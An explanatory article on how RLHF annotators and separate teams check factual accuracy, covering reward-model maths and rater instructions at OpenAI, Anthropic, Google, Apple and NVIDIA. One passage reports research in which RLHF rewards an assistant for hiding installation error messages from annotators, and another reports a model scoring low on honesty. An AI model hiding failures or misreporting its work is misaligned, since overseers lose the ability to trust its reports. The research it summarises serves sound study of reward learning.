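# Fact-checking in human feedback for AI models: a job for annotators or for separate teams

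## What does an annotator judge when rating a model's answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This gives them fluent language and a good deal of knowledge, but they do not yet reliably answer questions. Developers then train them further on examples and judgements of good answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that the model has written, and a training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. These people are called annotators or raters, and companies pay them to compare, score or correct a model's answers.

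Someone also has to check whether the answers are true. The annotator can do this while comparing them, or the company can assign it to someone else.

RLHF is now only one part of this later training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) also describes a newer method in which a program checks the result, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem. Language models now also supply some of the preference judgements, though outsiders do not know what share they supply for the latest systems. But a program can rarely mark the answer to a question about history or medicine, and a reader's judgement still matters there.

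### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened and who built it. The model writes two answers, and the company shows both to an annotator. Answer A reads: "The Suez Canal, one of the great engineering feats of the nineteenth century, opened to shipping in November 1867. Ferdinand de Lesseps, a retired French diplomat, founded the company that dug it, and the work took ten years. By joining the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, the canal spares ships sailing from Europe to India the long voyage around Africa." Answer B reads: "It opened in 1869. Ferdinand de Lesseps's company built it."

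The canal opened in November 1869, so A has the year wrong and B has it right. But A is better written and tells the user more.

The annotator compares two answers and picks the better one. Many interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", though developers often keep only the winner when they train on the result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and every pair counted as a comparison, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons.

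Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answers annotators will prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the last step, the language model being trained writes answers to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reads the answers at this step. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and about 31,000 for the last step.

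### What an unnoticed error costs

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical treatment of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, that the reward model gives the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 for A gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, because the probability depends only on their difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the comparisons. This penalty is small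 when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below.

No term in the formula stands for truth. Accuracy affects the scores only by way of the annotators' choices, and an error that they do not notice costs the answer nothing. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say that 88 per cent of the annotators who overlook the wrong year prefer A, for its polish and detail. If nobody notices the year, A's lead settles at about 2, the same as if A had given the right year. If half of them notice, and all of those pick B, A's share drops to 44 per cent and its score falls slightly below B's. The break-even point is at about 43 per cent: unless at least that many annotators catch the mistake, the answer with the wrong year keeps the higher score. (A real reward model pools many thousands of comparisons and may pick up from others that wrong dates lose, so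 the sum holds for this pair and need not hold for every answer the model scores.)

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an annotator who sees only part of what an AI system did and forms a belief about the rest. They prove that under their assumptions, which include an unlimited supply of comparisons, standard RLHF favours whatever behaviour looks best to that annotator, even where other behaviour would serve the annotator better. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Annotators who see a clean log and assume that all went well end up rewarding the hiding. An annotator who reads "November 1867" without looking it up is in much the same position, because they see the sentence but not the canal's history.

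Agreement among annotators is weak evidence that an answer is factually correct. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which they considered high for so complex a task, but two people who both overlook a wrong year also agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes preference data from the labels in a mathematics dataset, describing preferences as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and all the answers, including the preferred one, can be wrong.

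### Factuality, groundedness, honesty and helpfulness

An annotator who prefers one answer over another could be responding to several qualities, and the debate over who should check facts goes wrong when people treat those qualities as one.

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, and grounded if a given source supports it, even if that source is wrong. B's year is factual and A's is not. If the user had pasted in a travel brochure that gives 1867 and asked for an answer from the brochure alone, A's year would be grounded but false, and B's would be true but ungrounded. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) tests models on this distinction with a text that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so "Rome" is the grounded answer and "Paris" is the factual one. Many everyday tasks, such as summarising a document, call for groundedness first. On such tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT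 added information missing from the input in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3, the model it was built from.

Honesty is saying what one believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. A model lies when it states something else to get the reader to accept it. If a chatbot answers "1869" whenever someone asks neutrally, but writes "1867" to please a user who has insisted on that year, it is being dishonest. If it answers "1867" every time, it is honest but mistaken. An annotator who sees only the answer "1867" cannot tell whether the chatbot is dishonest or mistaken.

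A model can also score high on factuality but low on honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, gave GPT-5 the highest factuality score of the models it covered, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. One explanation the paper offers, but did not test, is that recent training rewards answers that seem helpful and so favours confidence over admitting doubt.

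Helpfulness is how well the answer serves what the user wanted. Answer A may be more helpful to a curious traveller, despite getting the year wrong, but less helpful to a student who needs the date for an exam. Helpfulness therefore depends partly on accuracy, and an overall preference combines the two without any record of how much each counted.

Researchers use "hallucination", "grounded" and "factuality" in different ways. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, found that some researchers reserve "hallucination" for statements that the source does not support, while others also apply it to nonsense. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), "grounded" refers to the model's training data, so the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains can count as grounded. Another survey, *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), includes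 reliable sources in its definition of factuality. This overlap between factuality and grounding has a practical reason, which becomes clear when someone checks answer A.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Factual verification means checking the statements in an answer against evidence outside it. The usual unit is the claim, the smallest statement that a person can check on its own. Answer A contains at least six claims and one remark that no source can confirm or refute.

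| Statement in answer A | What checking it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The canal opened in November 1867 | One look in an encyclopaedia | False: November 1869 |
| De Lesseps founded the company that dug it | A history of the company | True |
| He was a retired French diplomat | A biography that says when he left the service | True |
| The work took ten years | Two dates, and a decision about what counts as the start | True, counting from 1859 |
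| The canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea | A map | True |
| It spares ships from Europe to India the voyage around Africa | A map | True |
| It is one of the great engineering feats of its century | No source settles it | Opinion |

The one false claim is among the easiest to check, but a checker doesn't know in advance which claim is false. Checking one claim can also help to check another. A checker who sees the whole answer and finds that the work started in 1859 can add ten years and see that 1867 is wrong, but a checker who receives only the fourth row would mark it true.

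*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into a measure. Three language models wrote short biographies, averaging between 26 and 41 claims each. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 claims, and 40 per cent of them mixed supported and unsupported claims, so judging whole sentences would have been too coarse. One group of freelancers split the biographies into claims, working from a machine-generated draft, and another group checked each claim against Wikipedia. The work cost about $4 per biography, which pays for ten to sixteen minutes at the freelancers' rate of $15 to $25 an hour.

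A model's FActScore is the share of its claims that the source supports. Min and colleagues chose the word "supported" because they ask whether Wikipedia backs a claim, not whether the claim is true. Any checker who works from sources does the same, so verification shows only whether a trusted source supports a claim, and how well it tests factuality depends on that source. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that the annotators had marked as unsupported and found one where Wikipedia contradicted itself and was partly wrong.

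A score of this kind doesn't measure how much information an answer gives. B scores 100 per cent with two claims, while A scores five out of six although it contains more true statements. An answer can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about a man named Dick Hanley that gets a perfect FActScore because Wikipedia supports every claim. The paragraph as a whole is still misleading, since it doesn't make clear which person each fact is about.

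### Who rates, who checks, and for what purpose

Several kinds of worker can take part. Crowdworkers pick up small tasks on an online marketplace and may never deal with the company that wants the data. Contractors work for a data firm, such as Scale AI, that recruits and manages annotators for model developers. Reviewers check other annotators' work, and domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, handle questions that a general reader cannot judge. Laboratory staff write the instructions and sometimes rate answers too. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and chose them partly by how well their rankings matched those of its own researchers. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, an online chapter of his book, professional workforces now supply the data for the most popular models, and a smaller contract costs about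 $500,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the source of the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If none of the annotators can tell whether the correct date is 1867 or 1869, for example, their choices carry no information about which is right.

In a combined arrangement, the annotator who gives the preference rating also checks the facts. The person comparing the two Suez answers looks up the date, finds 1869 and takes it into account when choosing. In a split arrangement, one annotator says which answer is better, and a colleague, an expert or an automated checker checks the claims. The company then has to decide how to combine the two results.

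A company can arrange fact-checking differently for training and evaluation, since it uses human ratings first to train a model and then to evaluate it. OpenAI's main measure of InstructGPT was how often annotators preferred its answers to those of a baseline model, on prompts from users whose data had not been used in training. Much the same team did both jobs, but with different instructions. According to an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who had spotted the wrong year could properly have chosen A when labelling training data and B in the final evaluations.

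Checking answers also costs more for training than for evaluation. At Min and colleagues' $4 an answer, checking every answer that annotators ranked to train InstructGPT's reward model would have cost roughly $500,000 to $1.2 million. That estimate is too high because many of the prompts asked for stories or ideas with few facts to check. But an evaluation needs far fewer answers, so a company can afford to check them more carefully.

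## Who is told to check the facts?

Careful checking happens only if a company asks somebody to do it, and companies seldom publish their instructions to annotators. Outsiders rely on research papers, leaked manuals and workers who talked to reporters. Much of this material dates from before 2025 and describes past practice. The clearest recent evidence concerns Google and Apple. Outsiders know far less about what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently tell their annotators about checking facts.

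Most public instructions describe a combined arrangement. Companies have differed on how hard annotators should look for errors and how much an error should count.

### Early instructions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, truthfulness ranked above helpfulness. For these evaluations, OpenAI's 2022 paper defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. A summary could not add details that weren't in the source (groundedness), and other answers could not make clearly false statements about the world (factuality). If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer had to point out that she never did, rather than say that the reason was unclear.

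OpenAI also told the annotators how to weigh truthfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. They normally ranked the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They could prefer a less truthful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. If two answers were about equally helpful but wrong in different ways, they gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm a user.

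This is a fairly careful rule for weighing errors, but it does little to help anyone find them. The passages OpenAI published include no step for looking up claims, and "November 1867" is not clearly false to an annotator who doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened. OpenAI's hiring tests did not separately measure the ability to spot errors either. The company compared candidates' judgements with its researchers' on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. It also scored the replies candidates wrote to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Candidates who were good at spotting false claims might have scored higher on ranking answers, but only where the researchers had spotted the same claims.

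OpenAI was exploring ways to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness in training too, mainly by teaching the model to refuse some requests. It foresaw that no single rule about refusing would suit every application, because their levels of risk differ, and that the model might start refusing harmless requests.

Anthropic gave its early crowdworkers much shorter instructions, which fit on one screen. The GitHub user jareddk posted the undated text in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Workers chatted with the model about any task it could do in writing. It offered two responses at a time, and they picked the more helpful and honest one, or clicked a smaller button if they were unsure. Anthropic warned them that the model might invent information and web addresses, and asked them to fact-check it "if you can".

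Those three words make checking optional, and Anthropic did not say how to check or for how long. Unlike most raters, these workers made up their own tasks, so they could keep to subjects they knew. Some of the tasks Anthropic suggested would still have been hard to check, such as explaining a convoluted legal contract or finding useful papers for a researcher. A worker can click on a web address to see whether it is invented, but may need a lawyer to spot a misreading of a contract.

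### Google's instructions for Bard in 2023

Bard was the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg on guidelines that contractors had shared with the news agency, and interviewed several of the contractors. They worked for outside firms, including Appen and Accenture, and some earned as little as $14 an hour.

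According to the guidelines, raters judged an answer's helpfulness on six points, including how specific, up to date and coherent it was. They also had to make sure it contained no inaccurate, deceptive or misleading information. For this they could rely on what they already knew or on a "quick web search", and Google told them they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when assessing helpfulness. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. By comparison, the fee Min and colleagues paid for checking one short biography covers at least ten minutes of a freelancer's time.

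Google's guidelines included a worked example of how much an error should count. An answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, though it came out in 1988. The guidelines called the date "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question. That view is defensible for a single answer, since a reader who wants to know who Jackson was doesn't need the year of a film. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist who was then director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, found even small errors of this kind troubling, because they add to the impression that a chatbot's details are correct when they aren't. Such ratings also cause a problem if they are used to train a reward model, because an error that raters notice and excuse lowers an answer's rating as little as one they never notice.

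The workers complained that they lacked time and knowledge. They told Alba that they assessed answers on subjects from drug doses to state laws without any particular expertise. One example in the guidelines covered the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The workers didn't know where the answers came from or what happened to their ratings. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, had warned Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He also said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long.

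Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports that other raters told Insider much the same that year. They saw a prompt with two responses and had from 60 seconds to several minutes to pick the better one. Some said they ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects. One described the problem as having to do three hours of research for a 60-second task.

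Google replied to Bloomberg that its testing, training and feedback processes emphasise factuality. It suggested that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been training the model for tone, presentation and other attributes instead. It said that raters score on a sliding scale to give more precise feedback for improving the models, and that these ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and are by no means the only way it promotes accuracy. Google disputed the claim about automatic flagging and said that Appen handled its own employees' performance reviews. It also said that its suppliers, as the employers, decide on pay, hours and the tasks they assign.

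The remark about tone may mean that Google had already split the work, with some raters judging style while somebody else checked accuracy. Google did not say who that was, but it told raters in its guidelines to watch for inaccurate information, so accuracy was part of the job for at least some of them. The remark about direct impact doesn't show whether Google used the ratings for RLHF. In RLHF, ratings affect answers only indirectly, through the reward model, so Google's statement would be true whether it used the ratings this way or only to measure quality.

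### Gemini's raters lose the right to skip

The next reported change dates from December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the old and new wording from internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. Raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, could previously skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they had no knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form to view.

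One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass a task to someone better able to judge it. Google answered that raters judge style, format and other factors as well as content. It said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. In 2023 it had called the ratings feedback for improving the models. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were rating only what they understood, which might be the formatting.

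That argument depends on what Google does with the notes. If it sets aside the accuracy scores of raters who say they don't know the subject, it still gets a usable opinion on the layout and loses only the chance that an expert would have seen the prompt. If it pools all the scores, an answer with the wrong dose of a drug can earn credit for being clear and well organised. Google's statement did not cover this. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark the company had released the same week, but it measures groundedness and can't correct a rating from someone who didn't understand the answer.

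### GlobalLogic's raters in 2025

The Alphabet Workers Union said that about 1,800 GlobalLogic employees rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Outlook Business reported in 2025 that GlobalLogic, which belongs to Hitachi, had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search engine and added "super raters" for the AI products in 2023.

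Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* summarised a WIRED report in September 2025. Workers told WIRED that many of the super raters, whose job was to refine the AI's answers and make them sound more natural and accurate, had master's degrees or doctorates. One generalist rater, named as Alex, said Google's engineers had no time to gather this feedback themselves, and compared the raters to lifeguards who make sure nothing bad happens.

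By this account, the same people worked on both style and accuracy, as in Apple's and OpenAI's instructions, though these raters had more education than crowdworkers are usually thought to have. But a doctorate in history is little help with a question about tax law, and the workers did not specify how long super raters had for each answer or what evidence they could consult.

These accounts came out of a labour dispute. In its complaint, the union alleged that GlobalLogic had restricted discussion of pay on internal channels and fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, for raising it. By September more than 200 contractors had lost their work, and workers raised concerns about possible retaliation for organising. People in that position have reason to stress what is wrong with their jobs, but also to keep quiet. The contractors who spoke to Alba in 2023 withheld their names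 for fear of dismissal. Google's replies in February and September covered employment but not how raters check facts. Google said the workers were employees of Hitachi, GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions.

### Apple's manual of January 2025

Apple's written rules are stricter about errors. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page manual for people who rate a digital assistant's responses. The manual is marked confidential and dated 27 January. Apple did not respond to the site's request for comment before publication, and the site could not tell whether the assistant was Siri, Apple Intelligence or both.

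The rater must first assess the user's request, then score each response separately, and finally compare two responses. The separate scores cover instruction following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Because truthfulness has its own score, the rater must judge it before choosing the better response. An annotator who gives only an overall preference can skip that judgement without anyone noticing. Some research designs go further and have different people judge truthfulness and overall preference.

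Apple's definition of truthfulness depends on whether the user supplies reference material. If the user supplies none, the facts must be correct, and the rater must be able to verify them through a search or common sources. A true detail found only in an archive would fail. If the user does supply a text, the response must rest on that text alone, so "1869" would count as not truthful if the reference were the mistaken travel brochure. Apple uses "truthfulness" for both factuality and groundedness, but it tells the rater which one applies.

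The score has three levels. A response is truthful if everything in it is correct, partially truthful if the main answer is right but a supporting detail or the reasoning is wrong, and not truthful if key facts are wrong or invented. If a rater marks a response as less than fully truthful and then gives it the top satisfaction score, the rating software shows an error and blocks the submission.

In the final comparison, truthful and safe responses should always outrank misleading or harmful ones, no matter how well written those are. Search Engine Land also mentions that an emotionally aware response might beat a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. The two rules are compatible if the emotionally aware response contains nothing misleading, but in a borderline case a rater would have to decide which rule to follow.

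Apple revises these rules often. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) lists version 3.1 from 23 September 2024 and version 3.2 from 11 November, so the January manual was the third version in about four months. It may be out of date by now.

### The same errors under different rules

The table applies these instructions to the same two mistakes to show how they differ in practice. The first is the wrong film date in an answer about who Michael Jackson was, which is a side detail. The second is the wrong year in answer A about the Suez Canal, which is what the user asked for. All entries except Google's own verdict on the film date are inferences from the published wording.

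| Instructions | Wrong film date | Wrong opening year of the canal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT training data | A more helpful answer can win despite it | Answer A can win if the rater finds it more helpful overall |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT final evaluations | A much more helpful answer can win, since the subject is not high-stakes | Hard to call only slightly less truthful, so B should probably win |
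| Anthropic, early crowdworkers | No guidance on small errors | B should win if the worker checks the year |
| Google, Bard, 2023 | Minor, by Google's own verdict | Google's reason for excusing the film date does not apply |
| Apple, January 2025 | Partially truthful, so no top score | Probably not truthful, so B should win |

The instructions differ less on the canal's opening year than on the film date. Only OpenAI's training instructions leave much room for A to win once the rater knows the year is wrong. But every entry assumes the rater has found the error, and for the canal question, the effort the rater puts into checking matters more than the ranking rule. Apple's rater has to reach a verdict on truthfulness, Google's could stop after a quick search, and Anthropic's could skip the check.

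### Google Search in 2025 and 2026

Google does publish one set of rater instructions, the guidelines for people who assess its search results. In September 2025 it added examples for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that the new examples resemble the existing ones for featured snippets, which are short extracts from web pages.

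On 1 October 2026 Google drew on these guidelines to revise its advice to website owners. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* reports that Google now tells them to check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing it. Google's reason is that language models predict likely words and do not retrieve facts. This advice is much stricter than the quick search Google asked of Bard's raters in 2023, but website owners publish the text they check, while a rater only supplies one score among many.

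Automated systems do most of the claim-by-claim checking of AI answers in Google Search, according to a November 2026 Google document covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Before an answer appears, these systems compare it with web results, data feeds and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Before and after Google updates a model, further automated checks test whether the sources the model used and the pages it links to support individual claims. Google also runs its models on benchmarks and collects complaints from users.

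Human evaluators have a narrower job. Before a significant change goes live, they verify, for a sample of answers, that each cited page supports the text and gives useful context. Suppose an AI Overview dates the canal's opening to 1867 and links to a page with the same mistake. An evaluator who checks only whether the page supports the text would pass the answer, leaving the automated comparison with other sources to catch the wrong year.

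This is closer to a split arrangement than anything in the Bard guidelines, since software checks the claims and people check the citations. It applies to the AI features in Search, where answers include links that an evaluator can open. Google has given no comparable account of who checks the facts for the preference ratings used to train Gemini.

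## How can accuracy checking be separated from preference rating?

In Google Search, software checks the claims and people check the citations, which is one of several arrangements developers have tried. Research papers from NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several universities describe others in detail. The arrangements differ in how separate the accuracy check is from the choice of the better answer. At one extreme, a single annotator does both and records two scores instead of one. At the other, software selects the questions that need checking, checks the answers and feeds the results into training separately.

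### A separate accuracy score on the same form

NVIDIA has released several sets of human ratings of model answers under the name HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), who introduced the first set in *HelpSteer*, pointed out that ordinary preference data records which answer won but not why, so a reward model may learn to favour long answers just because they are long. Annotators therefore scored one answer at a time, from 0 to 4, on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To get the top score for correctness, an answer had to contain all the relevant facts and no errors.

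About 200 people in the United States did the rating through Scale AI. They first had to show that their English was good enough and take a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. At least two people reviewed each rating before NVIDIA made its own checks. For the second set, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more expensive procedure in which at least three annotators scored every answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer instructions helped, but part of the rise came from dropping the answers on which annotators disagreed most.

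The correlation between the correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.85 in the first set and 0.94 in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that either score could be predicted exactly from the other. Correctness alone therefore accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation in helpfulness in the first set and 89 per cent in the second. Adding the coherence, complexity and verbosity scores in the first set contributed almost nothing, and the total was still 73 per cent.

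Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models write so coherently that factual accuracy now determines how helpful an answer is. If so, helpfulness ratings already reflect most of what annotators know about accuracy. But annotators may instead form one overall impression and base both ratings on it. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings cannot show which explanation is right, but experiments that change an answer's style and keep its facts the same can. The definition of correctness also contributes to the correlation, because an answer that omits relevant facts is less helpful and scores lower on correctness, even if everything in it is true.

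The complete rating form is available for a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions gave their preferences on more than 40,000 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to rate answers to science questions, software engineering experience to rate code, and fluency in the language to rate non-English answers.

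An annotator who received the two Suez answers would first decide whether to rate them. NVIDIA told annotators to skip prompts that needed knowledge from after July 2024 or asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The Suez question does neither, so the annotator would score each answer from 1 to 5 on the five qualities. Next to the correctness score, the form has boxes for particular faults, with separate boxes for incorrect and missing information. Annotators could look facts up with a search engine but could not use AI tools. An annotator who looked up the year in answer A would tick the box for incorrect information and probably give it a 3 for correctness, which the guidelines define as a mix of correct and incorrect information.

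The annotator then chooses between the answers and gives a reason in a sentence or two. Helpfulness comes first and correctness second, and the effect of the errors matters more than their number. In NVIDIA's example, one answer correctly says that Spain won the 2024 European football championship but gets the date and the city wrong. The other gets both right but names England as the winner. The annotator should prefer the first answer, although it has two errors and the other has one.

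This form makes annotators consider accuracy before they choose, but it has several weaknesses. NVIDIA told them not to include their fact-checking links in their written reasons, so a reviewer reading those reasons cannot tell whether anyone looked up the year. Three to five annotators rated each pair, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. If four annotators take "1867" on trust and prefer A, and a fifth looks it up and prefers B, the filter discards the rating from the annotator who checked. Skipping medical and legal advice also removes many of the questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

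Developers may also leave the correctness score out of the reward model's training. In 2024 NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict all five scores, so a developer could see its estimate of correctness. The standard reward models in the 2025 paper learned from preferences alone, so the correctness score could affect them only by influencing which answer the annotator chose.

Researchers still use the first HelpSteer dataset. *ORBIT* (2026) uses its questions in an experiment on steering models. The experiment steers them towards helpful, coherent and concise answers but does not target correctness.

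### Marking the sentence that is wrong

A single correctness score doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the problems in the text. Each annotator saw a question, passages with the relevant knowledge, and one answer from a small language model. They first marked anything irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. In the rest of the answer, they marked facts that were wrong or that they could not verify from the passages. Finally, they noted any missing information and rewrote the answer to fix these problems.

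The researchers used these marks to train three separate reward models. One scores the relevance of each part of a sentence, another the factuality of each sentence, and the third the completeness of the whole answer. The language model then learns from a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factuality + w₃ × completeness

The developer chooses the three weights. The full formula also subtracts a penalty if the model strays too far from its starting point, which keeps its writing fluent. In the paper's illustration, a model answers a question about boiling water at high altitude. Its first sentence is relevant but false, so it scores +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. Its second is relevant and true, so it scores +0.3 and +0.5. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer a single score, −0.35 here, without showing which sentence was false. In the Suez example, A's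 first sentence would lose points for the wrong year, and the true sentences after it would keep theirs.

Keeping the scores separate also lets a developer put more weight on factuality without collecting new ratings. Wu and colleagues found that adjusting the weights changed how the model wrote, though there were trade-offs between the three reward models' scores.

The same workers also gave ordinary preferences, comparing four answers to each question. Each task took about six minutes per question. The workers agreed more often about each type of error than about which answer was better, although they seldom marked exactly the same words. Recording errors separately therefore didn't require a second team or take longer than rating preferences. But these workers were given the evidence, and an annotator who had to find it would need more time.

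In both human and automatic evaluations, the model trained on marked errors made fewer mistakes of all three types than one trained on preferences. The new rewards were both split by error type and attached to smaller pieces of text, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the separate factuality label. The language model, T5-large, is also very small and outdated by current standards.

### Checking an answer against its own quotations

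If annotators work faster when they have the evidence, a developer can train the model to supply it. OpenAI did this in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through Microsoft's Bing. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) observed in *WebGPT* that checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. WebGPT used text commands to search, open links and scroll, copied out useful passages, and then wrote an answer based on them.

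In OpenAI's WebGPT project, annotators compared two answers to the same question, each with its references, and judged them on accuracy, coherence and usefulness. OpenAI stressed that answers should rest on trustworthy sources, but the references spared annotators the "difficult and subjective process of independent research". Annotators could record other judgements, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on their final verdict of better, worse or equally good, which combined accuracy with coherence and usefulness.

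The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. Annotators preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56 per cent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions built around common misconceptions, 75 per cent of its answers were true, but only 54 per cent were both true and informative. (An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true.)

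DeepMind's GopherCite split the work further, between software and people. As *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) explains, software first confirmed that a quotation appeared word for word in its source, and people then judged whether it supported the answer. DeepMind trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to choose between answers and to train the language model. The system could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low.

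Annotators for Sparrow, another DeepMind chatbot, recorded their view of the evidence before choosing the reply they preferred. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) shows the screens they used. They first said whether a reply needed outside knowledge. For each reply that came with evidence, they then marked whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. For replies without evidence, they marked whether the reply was plausible and whether evidence could support it.

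All three were research systems built on models that are now obsolete. Chatbots with built-in web search, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have replaced them.

### When support and truth come apart

Judging whether a quotation supports an answer is quicker than judging whether the answer is true, because the annotator only has to read the answer and the quotation. But a quotation from the mistaken travel brochure would pass both of GopherCite's checks. The model also selects the quotation, so the annotator may never see an encyclopaedia that contradicts the brochure. Answer B has the opposite problem because it gives the right year but cites nothing.

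*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that answer financial questions, shows how often each problem occurs. It tested 18 systems on 230 questions based on real requests. Each system combined a language model with a program that gives it tools, such as web search. One AI model split the answers into claims, and another audited the claims in two stages.

In the first stage, the auditor looked for support for the claim in the system's record of search results, retrieved documents and calculations. The model's reasoning didn't count as support. In the second stage, the auditor decided whether the claim was true, searching for more evidence where the record was insufficient or contradictory. The benchmark counts a claim as a hallucination only if it has no support in the record and outside evidence contradicts it.

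Many unsupported claims turned out to be true. Treating every unsupported claim as a hallucination would have produced false alarms for between 42.72 and 91.45 per cent of those claims, depending on the system. The highest rate was for GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex program, which made 7,380 claims. The published percentages imply that about 1,190 of these had no support in the record. The auditor confirmed about 1,090 of the unsupported claims, refuted two and could not settle about 100. One confirmed claim was a textbook explanation of the cost of capital, which the model had evidently given without looking it up. If a developer penalised all of this model's unsupported claims, most of the penalised claims would be true.

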